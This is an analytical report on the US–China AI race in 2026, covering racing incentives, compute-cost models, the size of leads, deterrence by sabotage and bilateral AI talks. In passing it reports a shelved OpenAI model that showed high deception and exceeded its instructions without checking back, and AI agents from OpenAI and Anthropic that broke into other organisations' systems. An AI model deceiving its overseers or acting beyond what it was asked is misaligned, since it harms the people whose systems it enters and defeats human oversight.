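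Some researchers deny that racing is in a state's interest. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that people who think the United States should race regardless of what China does exaggerate the benefits of winning and ignore how a state's racing encourages its opponent to race. They also stress that speed leaves society less time to adapt. If they are right, a government that understood its own interests would take less risk than the simplest models predict. But their argument is about what governments should do, and a government can still race because it misjudges its interests.

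### China as a reason against rules

American politicians have repeatedly used competition with China to argue against AI rules. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws his administration considered too burdensome. The order said the country was "in a race with adversaries" for supremacy and that American companies had to be free of cumbersome regulation to win.

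Trump also objected to the state laws because he didn't want companies to have to follow fifty sets of rules, and because he thought some states were forcing ideology into AI models. He might have signed much the same order if China had no AI industry. That July, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, even though the ban's supporters had warned about losing to China.

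In June 2026 the same argument may have helped weaken a federal proposal. Trump signed an order asking companies to let the government examine powerful new models for up to 30 days before release. Quaggin, in *Trump's AI order seeks security safeguards without slowing race with China*, reports that the scheme is voluntary. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, reports that the original draft allowed up to 90 days and companies wanted only 14. Citing Politico and other outlets, it adds that the investor David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told Trump by phone that the plan would hold back innovation and weaken America's position against China. The White House had seemed ready to announce the order, then abruptly pulled back.

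This is better evidence than a speech, because Sacks reportedly made the argument in private when it could still change a decision. But Trump signed an order anyway, and the companies had their own reasons for wanting a shorter review, so nobody outside the White House can say how much of the 60-day cut was due to competition with China.

By September, with congressional elections five weeks away, the government was under more pressure to act. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had hacked into other organisations' systems. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a poll in which 73 percent of Americans worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent thought it would be good to slow AI development.

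On September 29 Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should have four layers of protection:

- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including cyber, biological and chemical dangers
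- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The companies also promised to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord is voluntary, although it leaves open making the measures law later. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies had already adopted or promised some of these measures. The executive order that Trump signed the same day (summarised in the White House's *Fact Sheet*, 2026) concerned the term "super intelligence" and added no safety rules.

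Trump explained that day why he was avoiding binding rules. Rugaber and colleagues report that he described AI as largely a contest between the United States and China in which there would be no "second place". He promised never to stifle the technology and said "we're leading by a lot." In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a large lead lets a competitor be careful, because its rival can't overtake it by cutting safety. Trump could therefore have used the lead he claimed to justify stricter rules.

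China was only one of several reasons to avoid such rules. Trump predicted that the technology would produce "unbelievable growth", and much of the data-centre investment he wanted came from companies that any rules would bind. AI executives and investors were also among the largest individual donors to a political committee aligned with him. In 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave it $25 million. These interests would exist without a foreign rival, but China is easier to cite than donors when defending light regulation.

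### The model OpenAI held back

On September 28, the day before the accord, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the two main reasons were that the model showed high levels of deception and that it was willing to go beyond what people had asked of it without checking back.

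OpenAI expected the cancelled model to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). The decision to cancel it is a counterexample to the idea that competition always makes developers release whatever they have. Sam Altman went further the next day, saying that OpenAI was pacing its progress and that this sometimes meant not training a model at all.

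OpenAI also gave up less by holding the model back than it might seem, because it already had strong products on sale. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two related models the week before, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A company might also withhold a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions because it is a poor product, even if its managers didn't care about safety.

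Outside pressure may have helped too. OpenAI made the announcement on the eve of a White House meeting about safety, while its agents' break-ins were in the news. The next day, during Altman's speech at a company event, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models started breaking into other organisations' systems. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes both that report and Altman's decision to delay selling shares to the public until the company could "make confident safety decisions". So OpenAI seems to have both ignored warnings and acted on them within a single year, though competition was intense throughout.

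### What would count as proof

Showing that racing causes risk-taking requires knowing what the same developers would have done without rivals. An executive might skip a test because a competitor is about to launch, but also out of overconfidence or eagerness for profits. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* separates three influences in its model: impatience, which a developer would have even without competitors; the danger to others that a developer disregards; and the contest itself.

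OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company can hold back in a competitive market, but it doesn't show that competition has no effect on how much risk companies take. Without competitors, OpenAI might have tested its earlier models for longer or noticed the problems sooner. Anthropic's decision in November to delay training its next model is also compatible with a race that makes every company less careful.

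Developers' written policies are more direct evidence, because some of them cite rivals as a reason to relax safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework so that it could lower its own requirements if another company released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the danger had changed, and to announce publicly that it was lowering them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise not to train more powerful models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards beforehand. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that it made little sense for Anthropic alone to be bound by such commitments while competitors pressed ahead. Both companies say they worry about AI, yet they made their caution depend on other companies' caution, as models of the race predict. They could still be using their competitors as an excuse, but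 doing so risks their reputations, since they advertise their commitment to safety.

The best causal evidence comes from outside AI. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein's *Race to the Bottom* (2025) studied biologists who work out protein structures, a field in which the first to publish gets most of the credit. The most promising proteins attracted more competition, and scientists finished those structures faster but did poorer work on them. This pattern was weaker among groups with less to gain from being first, which suggests that competition itself was responsible.

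Hill and Stein had thousands of projects, an objective measure of quality, and a group of scientists who weren't racing as hard. AI has only a handful of leading developers, and they all have rivals. Researchers could still compare how long a company tests each model with how close its competitors are to launching theirs. They would need the dates when testing began and ended, which companies seldom publish in full.

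## Does a race bring the technology sooner, and how long would a lead last?

Competition among companies has almost certainly brought advanced AI closer, because it has attracted far more money than any government offered. Rivalry between states has had a smaller and less certain effect, since governments have put part of their effort into slowing each other down. The resulting leads are short. Late in 2026, the best American models were roughly three to seven months ahead of the best Chinese ones, depending on the measure.

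### What rivals add and what they waste

Rivals bring in money, and they can also try different approaches at once. If ten teams work independently and each has a 10 percent chance of a breakthrough in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. China comes closer to having this many separate teams than America does. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American companies and a changing group of dozens of Chinese ones. But the teams aren't really independent, because nearly all of them train similar models in similar ways. If the method has a limit, they will probably all run into it.

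A company or country with rivals is also at a disadvantage if it waits. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. It says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

Competition can also slow the technology down, because companies that keep their methods secret have to rediscover one another's results, and they divide the available chips among themselves. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimated that putting all American AI compute under one organisation would give the largest project four to five times as much. That alone would bring larger training runs forward by about a year. This is a rough estimate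 of the delay from having several competitors instead of one, and it is probably too high, because without the competition investors might never have paid for so many chips.

States can slow a rival by refusing to sell it chips or by sabotaging its data centres. But trade controls needn't delay the technology itself. If manufacturers can sell every advanced chip they make, other buyers will take the chips that China can't get.

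### The price of a year

Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* gives no numbers for how steeply the cost of a technology rises the earlier it is built. For AI, suppose that the cost of building a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, as chips and methods improve. Building it *t* years early then costs *r*^*t* times as much. If *r* is 3, building it one year early costs three times as much, and two years early costs nine times as much.

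By the same formula, a state with 1/*k* of the leader's money can afford the capability log *k* / log *r* years later. With a ninth of the money and *r* = 3, it is two years behind.

The assumed rate matters a great deal. Berg and Ho assume that the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.3-fold a year. Better methods have helped more. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold fall each year. Combined with the 1.3-fold growth in computing power per dollar, it means the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about 3.7-fold a year.

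| Yearly fall in cost | Cost of being one year early | Cost of being two years early | Delay with a ninth of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold (cheaper chips only) | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 8.4 years |
| 2.4-fold (chips and slowly improving methods) | 2.4 times | 5.5 times | 2.6 years |
| 3-fold (the assumption above) | 3 times | 9 times | 2 years |
| 3.7-fold (chips and the central estimate for methods) | 3.7 times | 13.5 times | 1.7 years |
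| 6.9-fold (chips and rapidly improving methods) | 6.9 times | 47 times | 1.1 years |

If the poorer state benefited only from cheaper chips, it would be more than eight years behind. If it also got better methods, through published papers, downloadable models and researchers who change jobs, it would be less than two years behind. A leader that wants a long lead should therefore worry more about keeping its methods secret than about outspending its rival.

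China's position gives a rough test of the formula. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. By the formula, with a sevenfold disadvantage in compute and costs falling 3.7-fold a year, China should be about 18 months behind. Even at the fastest rate in the table, it should be a year behind. Its models are closer than that. Chinese companies have rented computers abroad, which these shares don't count as Chinese, and have copied American models. American companies also use much of their compute to serve customers rather than to train new models.

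### What a crash program could add

Berg and Ho also estimated the largest training run the United States could manage if the government pooled the companies' chips and spent the same share of GDP as it did at the peak of the Apollo program. That share, about 0.8 percent, came to $244 billion a year. They concluded that by the end of 2027 such a project could train a model with about 2 × 10²⁹ calculations, 500 times as many as the largest run at the time and 10,000 times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-4. If training runs kept growing about fourfold a year, companies would reach that size roughly two years later without a crash program.

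The project would need the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips for a hundred days. A war over Taiwan might persuade Washington to start a crash program, but it might also cut off the hardware the program would need. Electricity looked like less of an obstacle. The chips would draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, but American utilities already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the president could use the Defense Production Act to give the project priority.

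Money does less to relieve shortages of experienced researchers and time. Developers normally enlarge their models in steps, running experiments to find faults before they risk a very large training run. Each experiment takes time no matter how many chips are available. Berg and Ho suggest this is partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed far more human effort than expected.

This estimate dates from July 2025, and private spending has already passed the level it assumed for a government. Four American companies invested $410 billion in 2025, well above the Apollo figure. A government program that began now would gain mainly from pooling chips, which is worth about a year, and from quicker access to power. Gaining two years through spending alone would take 13.5 times what the companies invested in 2025, or about $5.5 trillion a year, more than a sixth of the American economy. Even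 then, a larger training run might not produce AGI, because nobody knows how much compute AGI requires or whether present methods can produce it.

### Measuring the gap

The simplest way to express a lead in time is to find when the leader first reached the follower's best score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this for models that anyone can download, the best of which are Chinese. On December 3, the highest-scoring of these was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 on an index that combines many tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier.

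The gap was only 64 days when Moonshot released the model on November 4. It has grown by a day every day since, and will keep growing until someone releases a better downloadable model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes the same pattern, in which the gap resets with every round of releases. China therefore looks closer behind when the gap is measured just after a Chinese release than just before one.

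Other measures give quite different impressions:

| What the measure compares | Date in 2026 | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, best downloadable model against closed ones | December | 93 days |
| Length of tasks that downloadable and closed models can finish | September | About 4.4 months |
| Cyberattack ability, best downloadable model against closed ones | October | 6–7 months |
| General ability, best Chinese model against best American one | December | 18 points, up from 4 in January |
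| Performance of Chinese and American models, in percent | October | About 3 percent, down from 6 percent in June |

The last two rows seem to contradict each other. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, called the gap of about 3 percent the lowest on record. The June figure comes from Bloomberg Intelligence, which found that the gap had usually been 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). But *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reported in December that no Chinese model was left in the top ten of the ranking by Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models.

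New American models explain part of this. In little more than a month, the top American score rose by seven points and the top Chinese score by one. The test also changed. In late October, *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro only three points behind the best American model on Artificial Analysis's index, but Huxiu reported a gap of 12 points at about the same time. The difference probably comes from a new version of the index, which gives more weight to unpublished questions, which developers can't prepare for, and to long tasks that a model must carry out by itself. Chinese models are weaker at these.

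Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that models from different years should not be compared on one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits the models of its own era. Once the leading models can answer nearly every question on a benchmark, a follower can close the gap in scores without catching up on harder tasks.

Cyberattack is one of the harder skills, and governments care about it more than most. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) found that the best downloadable model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, was about as capable at it as closed models had been half a year earlier. The British and American governments tested an earlier model, Kimi K3, in July and published the results in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, against an average of 76.2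 percent for the top American models, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

A model that is half a year behind can still do harm. In a test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each and without human help.

All these comparisons cover released models. American companies hold back stronger models for a time, and Chinese companies may do the same, so the gap between the two countries' best models could be wider or narrower than the gap between their released ones.

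### Chips, copying and theft

American export controls have probably held Chinese developers back, but less than the shortage of chips alone would suggest, partly because Chinese companies could still rent Nvidia chips abroad. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to stop this. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if the data centre that uses them supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

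A rough estimate from the formula is that a Chinese company would fall about six months further behind if the rule halved its compute and costs kept falling 3.7-fold a year. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses foreign compute entirely. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind. It is too soon to see the effect in test scores, because the models released in November and December had finished most of their training before the rule began.

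American companies are also trying to stop Chinese developers from distilling their models, and Huxiu attributes the widening gap partly to the American companies' success. Copying models this way takes relatively little compute, which would explain why China is closer than its share of the world's compute implies. If the crackdown works, the gap should widen towards the 18 months that the formula gives. If it stays at a few months instead, Chinese researchers are contributing more themselves than American officials tend to assume.

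Theft could close a gap almost immediately. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file and has enough chips can run the model. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that all the leading American laboratories are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has access to them. Outsiders can't easily check this. Even if it is true, stealing a model doesn't necessarily give the thief the ability to build the next one. The United States had the atomic bomb four years before the Soviet Union did, and historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviets a year or two.

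### Anthropic's six weeks

On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the announcement as a sequel to his September call for a slowdown. Amodei put the delay at six weeks or more, from November to January, in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He wanted the time mainly to protect the company's weights better and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. No incident had prompted the decision.

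Amodei called a six-week delay in pretraining "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The estimate used a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Lifland thinks it is slightly too low. Both judgments can be right, because six weeks is a long time between competing products, but Anthropic continues its other research during the delay and so loses little of the progress it would have made. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural break between training runs.

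Restricting research delays AI progress more than pausing pretraining does. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses each new leading model to develop more capable ones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) finds that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days if AI companies in general adopted it, and a 60-day wait by about four months. The delays are short because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates that companies could delay an intelligence explosion by about a year if, from January 2027, they limited research on new capabilities to 15 percent of their compute.

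These estimates all come from the AI Futures Project or rely on its model, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The group also wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does. Still, it argues that a single developer's pause has little effect because nearly everyone, including that developer, keeps working, and that reasoning is hard to dispute.

### When AI does the research

AI that speeds up AI research could make a given lead far more valuable without making it last any longer. Suppose an American company is three months ahead when its AI begins to do research four times as fast as people did. In the next three months it makes a year of ordinary progress. Its Chinese rival then reaches the point where the speed-up began and also starts to work four times as fast. The rival is still three months behind, but that gap now amounts to a year of progress at the old pace. A government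 that expected a year's advantage would have only three months to use it before the rival reached the same level.

The lead would lengthen if the rival couldn't speed up as much. AI systems that do research need chips to run on, and China has far fewer. If the leader's research sped up fourfold and China's only doubled, the leader would make a year's progress in three months while China would need six, and China would keep falling further behind. The lead could also lengthen if the leader kept its best models secret and used them only for its own research.

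According to Huxiu, something like this has already begun. It reports that Claude now leads 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development, up from less than 1 percent, and that a typical OpenAI researcher's AI agents do 5.7 working days of work each day. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's index of general ability, higher than expected from earlier progress, although Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is only one data point.

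Faster research could also shorten a lead. It reduces the compute needed to reach any given level of capability, and a follower benefits if the new methods leak or if it can work them out from released models. If the compute needed fell tenfold a year instead of 3.7-fold, China's sevenfold shortage of compute would put it about 10 months behind instead of 18. The leader might also run short of chips or electricity, or find further improvements harder to make, which would give others time to catch up.

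For now, the case for longer leads looks somewhat stronger, because the United States has most of the chips and its companies are getting better at preventing distillation, but one successful theft could reverse that. Time may also be short. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, though many others are sceptical. If Christiano is right, even a seven-month lead might not give the leader time to stop and make its systems safe.

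## Can rival states hold each other back, by threat or by agreement?

Rival states have held each other back before and might do so with AI, but the United States and China have barely started. In 2026 they agreed to discuss the dangers of AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. Neither has accepted a limit on how capable its AI may become.

### What would the winner do?

Many people who favour a race fear that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, quoted by Katzke and Futerman, predicts that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't". The advantage would come mainly from speed. A government could run millions of copies of a superintelligence and set them to breaking into enemy networks, tracking submarines and designing missile defences. If they did decades of military research in a few months,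 other states would have no time to adapt.

But to dominate a nuclear power, the winner would have to disarm it almost completely. China has about 600 nuclear warheads. If a surprise attack destroyed 99 percent of them, six would survive, and few American presidents would risk six cities for supremacy. The winner also couldn't rehearse the attack. A decisive advantage is possible but far from guaranteed, and it is less likely if the winner is only a few months ahead.

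In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern Branwen asks what the winner would do next. If the United States got AGI a year before China, and Chinese leaders responded with a crash program, American options would include hacking Chinese AI projects on a huge scale, bombing them, sharing the technology with China, or enjoying fast economic growth until China caught up. Hacking or bombing could start a war, and the other two options would give up the lead. Branwen expects governments to put off the decision and choose something easier.

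The United States was in a similar position from 1945 to 1949, when it was the only country with atomic bombs, and it did not use that monopoly to stop the Soviet program. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured a preventive war against the Soviet Union, but no president started one. For much of that time the United States had very few bombs, only 13 in 1947 by the official count.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has suggested a more modest use for a lead, calling it the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This use doesn't require attacking China. But the United States would need to stay ahead every year, so it is a reason to keep competing rather than a plan for winning.

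### Stopping a rival by sabotage

If the winner could dominate every other state, the others have a reason to stop anyone from winning. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that a state that saw a rival heading for superintelligence would disable the project before it was finished, and that knowing this would deter both states from trying. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

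A state would have reason to act against a rival building superintelligence, because the rival might use it to dominate others or might lose control of it and endanger everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how the threatened state could escalate. It could start with spying, then have hackers or bribed employees quietly spoil the training. If that failed, it could openly attack the computers that run power and cooling systems, and as a last resort fire missiles at the data centres.

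The threatened state first has to detect its rival's project. Satellites can find large data centres but not better training methods, so the state would also need spies, who might hack researchers' phones.

Deterrence also needs a clear line that the rival must not cross. Superintelligence itself can't be that line, because by then it would be too late to respond. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about AI that carries out AI research with no human involvement, but companies are handing over this work gradually. Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development, and nobody could say exactly when that share would become intolerable to China. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt to superintelligence research, argued in 2025 that MAIM would need changes to meet the conditions for deterrence.

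Finally, the rival must believe the state would attack. Suppose a state thinks a rival's project will let the rival dominate it with probability *p*. An attack would stop the project with probability *s* and start a major war with probability *w*. If the state considers war and domination equally bad, attacking makes sense when *p* × *s* is greater than *w*.

If *p* is 30 percent, quiet sabotage that works 20 percent of the time and carries a 1 percent risk of war is worth trying, because 20 percent of 30 percent is 6 percent, which is more than 1 percent. A missile strike that works 70 percent of the time and carries a 30 percent risk of war is not worth trying, because 70 percent of 30 percent is 21 percent, which is less than 30 percent. These numbers are only illustrations, but they show why a threat of sabotage is easier to believe than a threat of bombing.

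*Against racing to AGI* argues that if developers became very good at keeping out hackers and saboteurs, deterrence would depend on missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable. MAIM therefore works best when data centres stay vulnerable. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues also want companies to protect their models from terrorists and criminals, which would require security strong enough to stop those groups but too weak to stop the Chinese state.

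Sabotage may also only delay a rival. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel reportedly built, destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them fairly quickly. AI developers can keep copies of a model in several places and move the work to another data centre. The attacker might have to strike repeatedly, risking war each time.

RAND's *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) disputes the comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence. In a nuclear war, a state would retaliate after an unmistakable attack. Under MAIM, it would have to attack first, based on its spies' estimate of what a rival's software might soon be able to do. American estimates of Soviet missiles were far off in 1958, even though missiles are much easier to count than research ideas.

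Sabotage may also be unnecessary. James Fearon doubts that AI could disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. If he is right, a threatened state can protect its own missiles instead, which is cheaper and much less likely to start a war.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the policy researcher Oscar Delaney separates the case for MAIM into three claims and examines the grounds for each. Judging the claims separately is useful because an argument can be weak even if each of its steps is plausible. If three independent claims each had a 70 percent chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be only 34 percent.

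Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that powerful states will try to stop a rival from turning a lead in AI into permanent dominance. They think threats of sabotage are likely anyway, so governments should make them as stable as possible. That is sensible advice if the prediction is right, but open deterrence of the kind Hendrycks and colleagues describe has yet to appear. Trump promised in September 2026 that the United States would lead in "super intelligence", and no Chinese attack on an American training run has become public. Two months after that promise, Xi Jinping met him at the airport. China may be sabotaging projects secretly, or its leaders may not think that a decisive advantage is near.

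### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman also start from the belief that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage, but they use it to argue against racing at all. They point out that anyone who wants the United States to race has to believe that the winner could overpower every other state and that rival governments understand this. If both beliefs are true, they argue, racing leads to three dangers.

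1. Rivals have good reason to attack the project before it succeeds.
2. A decisive advantage requires a sudden leap in ability, which leaves very little time to learn how to control the system. Losing control of something that can defeat any army would also be catastrophic for the state that built it.
3. Even if the system obeys, the few people who command it could overpower their own country. An American victory might therefore end the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

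Secrecy doesn't help much. The United States gains no lead if China can steal the research, and if it can't, China may feel it has to attack. Rendall and colleagues add that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

One of Katzke and Futerman's own examples shows why a government might still race. Suppose American officials see a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20 percent chance that China builds it if they don't. If they consider the two outcomes equally bad, they will build it, because that carries the lower risk. An agreement would only have to bring the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10 percent to reverse that choice, even if it couldn't rule one out.

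The argument is strong against people who hold both beliefs, but it doesn't apply to a government that expects AI to make its economy grow and its army somewhat stronger. Most American officials seem closer to that position, which Katzke and Futerman themselves described in 2024 as the dominant view in American politics.

History suggests that preventive attacks are less likely than some fear. American officials considered striking China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964, and Soviet officials raised the idea of an attack in 1969, but neither country attacked. Great powers have generally let their rivals get the bomb. These cases are only partly reassuring about AI, since China's first bombs didn't threaten to disarm its rivals.

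If Chinese leaders don't believe that superintelligence would be decisive, they are unlikely to attack. Katzke and Futerman reply that the United States would then have no reason to race either. Their reply isn't quite right, because Americans might worry that Beijing will change its mind, and companies would still be racing each other for profit.

The third danger, a concentration of power, affects the two countries differently. An American president who cares about democracy has reason to fear it. It may deter Xi less, since he already holds more power than any Chinese leader since Mao, though he might fear that someone else in the party or the army would control the AI.

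Katzke and Futerman's weakest premise, about detection, is that a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe found that arms control works best under these conditions. A secret government laboratory might meet them. But American companies are pursuing superintelligence with the same chips, buildings and staff they use to serve ordinary customers, so inspectors would find it very hard to separate the two kinds of work.

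### What Trump and Xi agreed

American and Chinese officials met about AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. They later discussed AI during trade negotiations, and Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) describes this as the first AI dialogue under that arrangement. When Xi visited Washington from September 23 to 25, 2026, the two governments agreed to continue the talks and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which differ slightly.

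| | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House also announced that both countries would call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese government evidently didn't feel bound by this. The choice of term hardly matters while Trump uses "super intelligence" for all AI, but it could matter a great deal in a treaty, because a limit on superintelligence in the strict sense wouldn't cover any current model.

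Berkowitz notes that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to report, or how much each side would have to disclose. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in mid-November the governments still hadn't told the public who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. They made no commitment to slow AI development. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs at the summit, although the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

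Some people compared the channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline made an accidental war less likely, but the two sides kept building missiles and didn't agree to limit the number of long-range ones until 1972. A channel for AI incidents might stop one government from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate cyberattack, without slowing the AI race.

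Bessent gave more detail on November 10. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Sharing them could help both countries without giving either a military advantage. It could also reveal what each country can measure, so officials will probably hold some tests back.

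Six days later the Commerce Department issued its new rule on chips in foreign data centres. Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on November 19. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. Trump proposed cooperation in areas including "super intelligence". EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on the same trip he opposed global rules that could stifle AI.

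Accounts of what the two governments agreed don't match. Bessent told CNBC the next day that humans would always take part in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader agreement on safety. The Chinese account includes neither the military commitments nor the broader agreement, only Xi's general remark about human control. Until the two governments publish a common text, the safest conclusion is that they share the principle of human control.

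Even Bessent's version would be hard to enforce, because an observer can't tell from a missile's flight whether a person approved the launch. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and extending this to other major operations would be progress. But such a promise concerns how armed forces use AI, so both countries could keep it while racing towards superintelligence.

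Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. A consultant quoted in Ng (2026), *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, thinks they may prefer to build trust on easier subjects first, such as farm trade.

### What inspectors would have to check

An agreement to limit AI would probably restrict the size of training runs, because size is easier to measure than intelligence. Inspectors would need to know how many advanced chips each country has, where they are, and whether anyone is using them for a forbidden run.

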